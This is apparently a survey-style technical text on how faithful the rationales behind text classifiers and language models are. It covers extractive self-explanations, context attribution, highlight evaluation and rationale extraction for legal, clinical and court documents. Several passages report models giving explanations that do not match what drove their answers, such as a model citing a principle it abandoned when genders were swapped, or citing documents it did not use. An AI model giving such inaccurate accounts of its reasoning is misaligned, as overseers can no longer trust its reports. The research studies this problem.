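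Planting a shortcut in the training data would test the reply more directly than another agreement score. Developers could train a classifier on reviews in which "Iran" predicts a negative label, along with human highlights that never include the word, and then swap "Iran" for "Hawaii" in new reviews. If the predicted label still changed, training on the highlights would have made the explanations look better without stopping the classifier from relying on the shortcut.

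## Passages that language models cite for their own answers

The simplest way to get a rationale from a language model is to ask for one. After the model has labelled "A dull plot, and the jokes are not funny" as negative, a user can ask which words decided the label, and the reply might be "dull" and "not funny". Researchers call such a reply an extractive self-explanation. It looks like a highlight from LIME or MaRC, but those methods derive their highlights from how the model's output changes when the text is altered. The model generates its list as it would any other reply, so the list need not match what determined the label.

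*From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that the passages a model cites will often match those that influenced its answer, because the model writes the explanation without access to how it made the prediction. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. For the review of the film about Iran, where the label depended on "Iran", a list containing only "disappointed" would be both incomplete and unsound. Adding "Iran" would make the list complete, but it would still be unsound because it cites "disappointed".

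### Obtaining and checking a selection

Models are typically prompted to give a label, then one to three passages copied exactly from the input, then a short explanation. A program finds the copied passages in the input and marks their positions, which produces an ordinary mask. The search fails if the model has changed a word, and it is ambiguous if the passage occurs twice. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably identified the relevant document but were much worse at locating the exact passage in it. Matching each generated citation to the closest passage in the source improved the results substantially.

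Once the positions are known, the usual test is to delete the listed words, run the model again and check whether the prediction changes, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness, so it works even for models whose probabilities aren't available. However, it applies only to the list as a whole. The list "Iran, disappointed" would pass because deleting "Iran" changes the label, even though "disappointed" had no effect.

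The test also assumes that the model's answer is otherwise stable. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that requesting an explanation, or even adding "Please answer this question" to the prompt, can make predictions worse. An evaluator must therefore use the same prompt in both runs, and should also delete random words to see how often that alone changes the label.

### Self-explanations, attribution and human highlights

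Stephanie Brandl and Oliver Eberle compared all three in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They used open-weight versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models classified film review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, looked for signs of forced labour in English news articles, and checked claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. For the first two tasks, the researchers asked for a rationale only if the label was correct. The table shows agreement with human highlights, measured by Cohen's kappa.

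| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| **Film review sentences** | 21 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6, with a low of 0.31 for Mistral in Italian |
| **Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability** | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| **Forced labour: abusive conditions** | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| **Forced labour: excessive overtime** | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| **Forced labour: physical and sexual violence** | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
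| **Climate claims** | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

All four forced-labour rows come from the same collection of articles, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. Excessive overtime and violence have telltale words such as "hours" and "sexual", while abuse of vulnerability can be implicit. The low scores on climate claims partly reflect disagreement among the three annotators, whose kappa was only 0.36. A model that agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other would still have scored poorly.

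Brandl and Eberle measured faithfulness by masking words step by step and tracking the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the alternative. They left the climate claims out of this test. They compared the self-explanations with human highlights and two attribution methods, input-times-gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. Masking the words from the self-explanations made the gap fall most steeply, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. Human highlights did about as well or slightly worse, and the two attribution methods usually did worse than both.

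This result is less favourable to self-explanations than it looks. A self-explanation lists words without ranking them, so the researchers ranked them with a search that repeatedly picked the word whose masking lowered the score most. Like ISR, this search optimised nearly the same quantity that the test measured, whereas the attribution methods used their own rankings. When the researchers masked the self-explanations' words in random order, the score fell less. The results show that the models' lists contained influential words, but not that the models could distinguish those words from the others they listed. The comparison with human highlights is fairer because the same search ranked both.

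The attribution methods also gave much of their score to tokens outside the evidence. The highest-scoring token was often a marker that opens the text, which the network needs for its internal processing but which is meaningless to a reader. In the news articles, these methods favoured items such as "Reuters", "CNN", dates and web addresses. Common function words made up 12% to 25% of their top tokens, compared with 34% to 39% for human highlights and 35% to 38% for self-explanations. Self-explanations thus look more like what a person would mark, perhaps because the model has learned from human text what evidence looks like. That would make them plausible whether or not they were faithful.

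### When the explanation changes language

A company in an English-speaking country might use a model to sort complaints written in Hindi and want the explanations in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the cited evidence. They translated test examples from English into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for a label, one to three copied passages and a short explanation. The passages always stayed in the language of the input and only the language of the explanation changed, so any difference in the selected passages came from the instruction about the explanation's language.

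Here comprehensiveness is the share of labels that change when a program masks the cited passages, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when it masks everything else. Higher is better for both. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi input.

| Task | Language of the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overlap with human rationales (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logical relation between two sentences** | Hindi | 0.719 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
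| **Logical relation between two sentences** | English | 0.461 | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | Hindi | 0.579 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | English | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.243 |
| **Hate speech (HateXplain)** | Hindi | 0.616 | 0.312 | 0.354 |
| **Hate speech (HateXplain)** | English | 0.567 | 0.361 | 0.290 |

Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.01. The drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. Overlap with human rationales rose in 12 of the 16 combinations that did not involve hate speech, but in only 4 of the 8 that did.

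In one example, the first sentence says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house, and the second says that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When the model explained its label in Hindi, it cited both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed the label. When it explained its label in English, it cited only "it was raining", and masking that did not change the label. In a hate speech example, the model cited a Chinese slur when it explained itself in Chinese. In English, it cited the more general hostility around the slur instead, which did not affect the label.

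Banerjee and colleagues infer that the passages cited for the English explanations summarized the evidence rather than caused the answer. A good summary supports the answer by itself, but removing a cause should also make a difference, and removing these passages made a difference less often. A change in length can't easily explain this, because both scores tend to rise with the length of the selection.

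Two other explanations are possible. A cited passage may be one of several real reasons, as in the police violence case where either paragraph was enough. The selection would then be sound but incomplete. The labels may also have become less sensitive to masking of any kind. In 50 of the 54 settings that Banerjee and colleagues report, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to between 0.8 and 1, so when one rises, the other nearly always falls. Masking random passages under both instructions would show how much of the shift depends on the cited text.

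The word "summary" also fits some tasks better than others. A sufficiency of 0.612 on FEVER means that the cited passages alone often preserved the label. But 0.387 on the first task is close to the one in three expected from random guessing among three labels, so those passages were hardly self-contained. Under any of these explanations, it is still better to audit a model in the language of the input and to treat an explanation in another language as a convenience for the reader.

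### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Many systems now give a language model a set of retrieved documents and ask it to answer from them. Finding out which parts produced the answer is called context attribution. It differs from explaining a classifier because there is no fixed label whose probability could fall. Instead, researchers keep the original answer and measure how likely the model is to generate it from a reduced context. If Y is the answer, with tokens y₁ to y_T, C the context and X the question, then

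log p(Y | C, X) = Σ log p(y_t | C, X, y₁ … y_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to T

If an answer has a probability of 0.60 with all the documents and 0.06 without one paragraph, that paragraph's effect is the drop in log-probability, which is log 10, or about 2.3. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two standard tests of context attribution methods. The first measures the drop after the highest-ranked passages are removed. The second removes various combinations of passages and checks whether the methods' scores predict which removals cause the largest drops.

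The main difficulty with long contexts is the amount of computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) defines the contribution of each context token to each answer token as a Shapley value. This value considers every subset of the other tokens, and a long text has far too many subsets to try. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up existing attribution methods with a search guided by the results so far. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on different sets of passages, scores each set by how well it supports the original answer, and more often selects passages that have scored well before. This method needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods and found the relevant passages at least as well.

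The model can instead add citations itself, which takes almost no extra work. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) warns that a citation can be correct without being faithful. A model asked for the capital of Germany may have learned the answer in training, write "Berlin", and then cite a document because "Berlin" appears in it. If the document does say that Berlin is the capital, a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, even though the model didn't use the document to produce its answer.

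*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal whether a model used a document, so researchers have to look inside the model. This seems right for facts the model has already learned. If removing the document doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the document when it was present and memory when it wasn't, just as it can use one redundant passage when another is removed. But researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing documents that contradict what the model has learned.

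### Can a highlight show which of two passages the model used?

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025; also a chapter of Sun's thesis on varied explanations) tests highlights in cases where the model's answer shows which source it used. One example asks where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model would answer "Newport" from memory, but one passage places the club in Ankara and another in Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the first passage, so a good highlight should favour words from that passage. Other tests paired a conflicting passage with an irrelevant one, or gave the model only one passage to check whether the highlight showed that it had answered from memory.

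They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Three of the highlighting methods were familiar: masking each token in turn, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one influential part of the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is their own. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small units that each draw information from certain earlier tokens. MechLight computes how much each head directly adds to the scores of the two competing answers:

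head score = contribution to "Ankara" − contribution to "Calgary"

If the model answered "Ankara", MechLight picks the head with the highest score and highlights the tokens it attended to.

With two passages, the five highest MechLight scores in each passage removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used. The five highest masking scores removed 17.9%, and those from integrated gradients and attention removed much less. If a model used each passage half the time and every highlight were equally informative, removing a quarter of the uncertainty would raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to about 79%. This estimate may be optimistic, because Sun and colleagues note that the measure tends to overfit.

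For individual questions, no method consistently ranked words from the right passage above words from the wrong one, especially when the passages were long. Masking and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The preference remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so it depended on position rather than content. The models may be more sensitive to some positions, or the preference could come from the methods. Either way, a reader who saw a highlight in the second of two long documents would learn little about whether the model had used the highlighted text.

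It was easier to find the answer word than to tell whether the model had used it. With one conflicting passage, integrated gradients typically ranked the answer word, such as "Ankara", about third among the tokens, but its scores removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. In a sample of cases where the answer word was not in the top five, the highlighted tokens were words such as "The", names near the answer, or the question word.

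Integrated gradients and attention had done well on the usual faithfulness scores, and Sun's thesis concludes that highly faithful highlights can still be poor indicators of how a model uses its context. Masking did well both on those scores and on a test in which the right answer is known, so the scores have some value, but they can't replace such a test.

MechLight has an advantage in these tests because it receives both candidate answers and looks for the head that favours the one the model gave. That head probably attended to the word "Ankara", which appears in only one passage. Anyone who knew the two candidates could find the right passage with a text search. The tests can still expose methods that fail in easy cases, but success in them doesn't show that a method would work when two passages contain the same information or when the answer combines them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge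 that every answer in their tests comes from one dominant source.

### Predicting what the model will do next

The evidence so far gives little reason to trust a model's account of its own answers. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reported a more encouraging result from a different kind of test. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. Their test has four steps:

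1. Give a model a description, for example of a patient, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Find a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Have a second model predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Run the first model on the new case and check both predictions.

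The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five other models acted as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%, but between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped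 the men and the women.

This test uses only complete, realistic inputs, so unlike removal, it can't be distorted by strange reactions to cut-up text. It also gives credit for a general rule such as "the risk is higher for older patients", which deleting words can't test. But it doesn't check whether any particular piece of text influenced the original answer, since an explanation might help because it describes how any sensible model would decide.

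Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but about nine tenths of the benefit required no such knowledge. The result is some evidence against the claim that a model has no access to how it reached an answer, but it does not show that its explanations are mostly introspection. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can learn to explain their answers more faithfully. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to mention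 inserted words mainly when those words had changed the answer.

These explanations were free text about short profiles, so they provide little evidence about quoted passages. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a Wikipedia passage and a question, and explained the answer in several ways. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

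| Explanation shown to the observer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Most important sentence, by an attribution method** | 13.8 |
| **Most important sentence and the top word within it** | 8.6 |
| **Most important word** | −0.3 |
| **Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model** | 2.1 |
| **The model's own explanation, written after its answer** | 3.5 |

Showing three sentences instead of one raised the gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, which supports using rationales made of several passages. Single words did not help, probably because they lack context.

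It is unclear, though, why the evidence for one answer should help to predict the answer to a different question, or why adding a word to the best sentence removed over a third of its benefit when the observer still had the sentence. GPT-5 mini may have reacted to the form of the explanation as well as its content. In a second experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with and without explanations. The benefits of the attributed sentences did not carry over reliably, so the ranking of explanations may depend on the person or model using them.

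## Extracting rationales from long documents

A rationale can be faithful only if the classifier processed it, and many classifiers process only part of a long document. BERT and most of its variants accept at most 512 tokens at a time. They compare every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. A 2,800-token court case needs about 30 times as many comparisons as a 512-token text.

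The simplest way to fit a long document within a classifier's input limit is to cut the text. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, about 80% of which exceed the limit, and keeps only the first and last 256 tokens of each. The classifier never receives the middle of a long case, so a highlight on a decisive paragraph there could not be faithful, though it might persuade a lawyer. Comparing highlights with annotations of the full case would also penalise an extraction method for missing passages that were cut.

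Other designs process more of the text. Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens. Most tokens exchange information only with their neighbours, while a few global tokens connect to the whole text. A hierarchical encoder splits the document into chunks, encodes each separately, and combines the results with a second, smaller network. *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) also tests simpler ways of combining the results, such as averaging.

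Splitting a long document into chunks can cut a piece of evidence in two. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) made this less of a problem and improved performance by starting each chunk with some text from the previous one. Short chunks of up to 128 tokens worked well for hospital discharge summaries, while court cases benefited from longer ones. Chunks that followed paragraph boundaries were no better than equal chunks on court cases and much worse on discharge summaries, so the best chunks for a classifier may not be the best ones to show a reader.

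### Words, snippets, sentences or paragraphs

The unit determines how precise a rationale can be and how many candidates to test. The table gives approximate numbers for a case of 2,800 tokens, assuming 60 paragraphs and sentences of 25 tokens. The snippets are 50 tokens long, and each overlaps the next by half.

| Unit | Candidates | Possible pairs | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokens** | 2,800 | 3.9 million | Can isolate a single name or number | Hard to read without context |
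| **Fixed-size snippets** | 110 | 6,000 | Work on any text, including emails and spreadsheets | Start and stop in mid-sentence |
| **Sentences** | 110 | 6,000 | Usually readable | May depend on earlier sentences |
| **Paragraphs** | 60 | 1,800 | Often make sense alone | Include a lot of irrelevant text |

Highlighting large units of text can hide a shortcut. If a classifier's decision depends on one name in a 100-word paragraph, highlighting the whole paragraph is faithful, but a reader will probably attribute the decision to something else in the paragraph.

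*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) extracts sentences as rationales. The predictor receives only the selected sentences, and a setting controls how many the selector keeps. With human rationales for a quarter of the training examples, the model could perform as well as one given the full text. Chalkidis and colleagues extracted paragraphs from their court cases because each numbered paragraph of facts is coherent by itself.

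Measuring each unit's effect by removing it takes one model run per unit. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation for language models by reusing calculations the runs share, substituting a smaller model, and scoring large blocks of text before scoring the smaller pieces of the most influential ones.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a method whose number of runs does not grow with the length of the text. It treats removal as a matter of degree, with a weight of 0 for a token that stays and 1 for a token that is gone. Gradients show how the output starts to change as each weight rises from 0. The method then estimates how this effect bends as the weight approaches 1, using random combinations of tokens to estimate the bend for all tokens at once. For an error of about ε, the number of runs is proportional to

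√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the guarantee holds only if the complicated joint effects of many tokens are small. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

Even exact results would miss duplicated evidence, which is common in long documents, so removing the whole rationale at once is also worthwhile. Masking all the blocks of text cited by *DocTrace* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, changed 82.8% of its answers, while masking the same number of uncited blocks changed 9.6%. This test takes two additional runs per question regardless of document length, but it does not show whether every cited block mattered.

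### Removed paragraphs that leave traces

A hierarchical encoder uses one network to encode each paragraph separately and a second to mix information between paragraphs. This makes it possible to encode a document once and then delete the numerical representations of unwanted paragraphs instead of their text. The deletion has to happen before the second network runs, because afterward the representations of the remaining paragraphs may contain information from the deleted ones.

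Suppose an encoder gives each paragraph of the police violence case a single number for evidence of violence. The paragraph about the beating gets 1, and the one with the applicant's date of birth gets 0. The second network then adds a fifth of each paragraph's number to the other's, which raises the date of birth paragraph to 0.2. If the predictor outputs a violation for any number above 0.1, it will do so from the date of birth paragraph alone. This irrelevant paragraph then looks sufficient, and removing the paragraph about the beating seems to make no difference.

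Chalkidis and colleagues mask paragraphs after this mixing step, and acknowledge that some information probably leaks in all the models they compare. Masking the text before encoding it prevents this leakage, as does deleting representations between the two networks if the chunks do not overlap. In the overlapping version that Dai and colleagues tested, the first quarter of each chunk came from the previous one, so the chunk after a deleted one would still contain part of its text.

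*Why do you think that?* (2020) takes the strict approach and encodes only the selected sentences. Its models were competitive with an ordinary BERT classifier on two reasoning tasks. However, without its context, a sentence such as "He was beaten there" doesn't show who was beaten or where, and encoding every candidate separately takes a lot of memory. The selector can also still read the whole document and signal its decision through what it selects, as with the comma that meant "positive".

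### Finding the relevant passage in legal document review

In American lawsuits, companies often have to search huge collections for documents that fall within the scope of a request. Lawyers call these documents responsive. One relevant passage can make a whole document responsive, so a reviewer who knows where that passage is can check the classification quickly.

Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used documents from a concluded case in which attorneys had highlighted the reason for each responsive label. They kept 23,791 responsive documents whose highlights were 10 to 250 words long and matched the text exactly. These documents averaged 970 words. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weights for the words in a text.

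The study divided each document into overlapping snippets and ranked them with two models. The document model was the classifier itself, trained on whole documents and applied to one snippet at a time. The rationale model was a second classifier, trained to distinguish the attorneys' highlights from random snippets of other documents. Recall is the share of documents in which a top-ranked snippet overlapped with the attorney's highlight. The study gives no random baseline, so the last column estimates one for a document of average length with a highlight of 52 words, the average in the full collection.

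| Snippet length | Snippets shown | Recall: rationale model | Recall: document model | Random snippets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 words** | 1 | 48% | 44% | 10% |
| **50 words** | 5 | 79% | 75% | 45% |
| **100 words** | 1 | 47% | 51% | 15% |
| **100 words** | 5 | 82% | 82% | 60% |
| **200 words** | 1 | 45% | 60% | 25% |
| **200 words** | 5 | 88% | 89% | 85% |

The highest figures are the least impressive because a document of average length has only about ten 200-word snippets, so five of them cover most of it. The result for the best single 50-word snippet is much more impressive, although that snippet missed the attorney's passage in more than half of the documents.

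The rationale model did worse on longer snippets, probably because its training examples contained few irrelevant words. The document model was trained on whole documents and was less affected by irrelevant words. It also needs no highlights for training, which avoids the expense of having attorneys make them.

Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, added a ranking based on removal. If d is the document, s a snippet and p the document model's score, the removal score is

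(p(d) − p(d without s)) / p(d)

or zero if removing the snippet raises the score. This is comprehensiveness as a share of the original score, whereas scoring a snippet alone resembles a sufficiency test. On the same collection, but with a stricter rule for overlap, the top 50-word snippet matched the attorney's highlight in 35.0% of documents when ranked by its own score and in 34.3% when ranked by removal. With five snippets, the figures were 68.7% and 64.5%. The researchers suggest that removal did worse partly because some documents contain several responsive passages.

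The two rankings often succeeded on different documents. Among documents that the classifier flagged and where at least one ranking put a correct 50-word snippet first, both did so in only 59%. Yet combining them with a third, keyword-based score raised recall by less than half a percentage point.

Snippet scores can also reveal documents that the classifier missed. In a search of former Florida governor Jeb Bush's public emails for messages about protecting manatees, one email chain scored only 34.82 out of 100. A snippet objecting to speedboat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95 on its own, and the rest of the chain scored 2.92. The chain had turned into a long administrative discussion, which lowered its overall score.

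In both studies, recall measures the plausibility of the snippets, not their faithfulness. *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study, had no attorneys' highlights and instead measured the effect of removing snippets. The researchers used the document model to pick high-scoring snippets from responsive training documents, then trained a snippet model on them. They removed each model's high-scoring snippets from test documents and recorded how much the document model's score fell.

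| Legal matter | Fall in score: document model's snippets | Fall in score: snippet model's snippets | Words removed: document model | Words removed: snippet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.47 | 0.70 | 94 | 190 |
| **B** | 0.31 | 0.31 | 67 | 97 |
| **C** | 0.34 | 0.52 | 113 | 218 |

The researchers conclude that the snippet model is better when the document model is accurate, as it was for matters A and C. But they acknowledge that the snippet model removed more text, about twice as much in those two matters. The averages also cover different documents, since each model found high-scoring snippets in different ones. A fair comparison would remove the same number of words from the same documents.

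### Separate evidence for each diagnosis

A hospital discharge summary may need fifteen rationales, whereas a document marked responsive in legal discovery needs only one. Hospitals assign each patient several codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and each code needs its own rationale because the evidence for diabetes, for example, usually differs from the evidence for high blood pressure.

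Many coding models therefore compute separate attention weights for each code. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tests three such models and presents a new set of human rationales for comparison. Medical professionals annotated 150 discharge summaries, averaging 14.8 codes and 35.9 highlighted passages each. An earlier dataset averaged only 14.1 passages for 11.6 codes, often one per code, so a method could be penalized for finding a second valid mention.

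Li and colleagues tested faithfulness using the tokens with the most attention as the rationale. PLM-ICD, the strongest model on sufficiency, needed only 200 tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text. With only those tokens, the precision of its top-ranked codes fell by about 10% when it chose from the 50 most common codes and by about 25% when it chose from all of them. Removing each model's top tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than the other models, which Li and colleagues attribute to its ability to find relevant information in the remaining text.

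These scores measure overall coding performance, so they do not show whether the passages highlighted for diabetes were the reason for the diabetes code. A more specific test would remove those passages and check whether the probability of diabetes falls while the probability of high blood pressure stays about the same.

The attention-based rationales were very implausible, with a token F1 of between 3% and 5% against the human highlights. Medical terms linked automatically to codes scored 6%, and passages selected by Gemini 2 Flash, a Google language model, scored 30%. But Gemini selected its passages to explain why a given code suited the patient, without access to the coding model's computation. They are therefore more useful as evidence for a human coder to check than as an explanation of the coding model's decision.

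The plausibility of extracted rationales also depends on the annotators' conventions. Gemini's token F1 for high blood pressure rose from 27% to 54% after it was given examples from five annotated summaries. Gemini also had to be prompted for one code at a time, because it missed passages when prompted for all the codes together.

Li and colleagues used Gemini's passages to train a model that marks words and assigns a code to each marked passage. On the 50 most common codes, the model's F1 for exactly matching human passages was 26.5%, against 4.1% for PLM-ICD's attention weights. It was worse than PLM-ICD at coding, with an F1 averaged over codes of 53.5% against 61.1%. When they instead guided PLM-ICD's attention towards Gemini's passages, coding performance hardly changed and plausibility rose by only about one point.

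Clinical text can also contain a lot of useful information outside the human rationale. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, studied pathology reports that specialists had labelled with one of 69 primary cancer sites. The specialists' 99,125 highlights covered about 4% of a report on average. The table shows the accuracy on full reports of two versions of Clinical Longformer, a Longformer trained on medical text, after different kinds of training.

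| Training text | Standard version | Version with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlights only** | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| **Reports without the highlights** | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| **Full reports** | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| **Full reports and separate highlights** | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| **Full reports and as many additional reports** | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Removing the specialists' words from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy, so the rest of the report must usually reveal the cancer site too. A model trained on full reports may still rely on the highlights, because each row, as with ROAR, describes a newly trained model that can learn to use whatever clues remain. The models trained on highlights alone did poorly partly because they had trained on texts of about 14 words and then had to classify reports of about 550.

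Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports, rather than highlighting passages, to improve accuracy. Adding highlights to the training data did make the attention weights slightly more plausible as explanations.

### When debiasing changes the explanations

Developers sometimes retrain a classifier to make it fairer, and more faithful explanations might seem to be a sign that the retraining worked. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, published in October 2026, tests whether fairness and faithfulness improve together. Its classifier, LegalBERT, reads shortened court cases and predicts which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue.

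The debiasing method relies on a psychological theory that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth and competence. It takes 38 pairs of words with opposite meanings on these dimensions and adds a penalty for each pair in a training batch:

max(0, cosine similarity of the two words + 0.5)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for representations that point in opposite directions to 1 for those that point in the same direction, and the penalty disappears once a pair's similarity reaches −0.5. The table gives averages over five training runs. The prediction gap is the difference between how often the classifier predicts an article for cases that mention certain groups and how often it does so for other cases.

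| Measure | Original | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| **F1, averaged over articles** | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| **Prediction gap, gender** | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| **Prediction gap, ethnicity** | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| **Sufficiency of the top 5% of tokens (lower is better)** | 0.128 | 0.170 |

Fairness did not improve, and the small fall in F1 was within the normal variation between runs. Comprehensiveness stayed about the same, but sufficiency became worse in all five runs. It worsened by nearly as much, from 0.123 to 0.162, with randomly paired words, so the change came from this kind of penalty in general and had nothing to do with stereotypes.

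It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. Keeping ten times as many tokens should make a rationale more sufficient, but the original model's sufficiency score was 0.129 with the top 1% of tokens and 0.128 with the top 10%. The debiased model's score rose from 0.160 to 0.180. The scores may mostly reflect how each classifier reacts to a text made almost entirely of mask tokens, a problem the study acknowledges. The token rankings may also be noisy, since SHAP ranked up to 512 tokens using only 128 altered copies, although integrated gradients gave similar results. Either way, the explanation scores changed while fairness did not, so an auditor has to measure fairness directly to know whether a classifier has become fairer.

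## Rationales in court judgments: what models and lawyers select

Unlike most long documents, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) contain the judges' explanation of their decision, in which they often cite the numbered paragraphs of facts they considered. Researchers studying rationales can therefore compare the passages a model selects with those the Court cites and those lawyers mark.

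### What a judgment contains

*How Much is a Human Right Worth? (2026)*, a benchmark for predicting how much compensation the Court awards, describes the usual structure of a judgment. The Facts section recounts the events and the proceedings in the national courts. The Law section has a subsection for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant accuses the state of violating. A part on Article 41 covers compensation, and the operative provisions state the formal ruling. A model that read the whole judgment could copy the outcome, so researchers usually give models only the Facts section.

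The Court's registrars write the Facts and choose how to summarise and frame the material, as Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dissonance to Insights*. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (2024) adds that the text is typically not final until the outcome is known, so "judgment prediction" is retrospective classification. A classifier may learn how registrars describe cases that applicants have won. A highlight on such wording would be faithful, but it would not help a lawyer preparing a new application.

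### Predicting allegations instead of rulings

The Court normally rules only on the articles that the applicant has invoked. A model can therefore predict either the alleged violations or those that the Court found. In the police violence case, the alleged violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture, follows fairly directly from the description of the beating. The ruling also depends on legal argument and earlier judgments, most of which are missing from the Facts.

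Chalkidis and colleagues chose to predict allegations for this reason. A lawyer who read only the facts of 50 cases identified the alleged articles with an F1 of 92.3, and their best model reached 87.6. Some of the lawyer's errors had to do with tactics. He expected a few allegations of torture or unlawful detention that the applicants had not made, and suggested that attorneys advise against such allegations when there are no documents to prove them.

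Some articles were much easier to predict than others. On development data, F1 was 85.9 for Article 3 but 29.2 for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, although both had around 1,700 training cases. The lawyer explained that Article 3 depends heavily on the facts, whereas applicants invoke Article 13 in many different ways, often because of procedural technicalities.

### Silver and gold rationales

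The dataset contains 11,000 cases, with 9,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. Cases average about 25 paragraphs of facts. A program collected the silver rationales by searching the Court's decisions for references such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4" and retrieving those paragraphs. For the gold rationales, the lawyer went through the 50 cases and marked the paragraphs that clearly indicated an allegation. These cases concerned only the articles on life, torture, liberty and fair trials, because applying those four depends most on facts. Results may be better on these articles than they would be on others.

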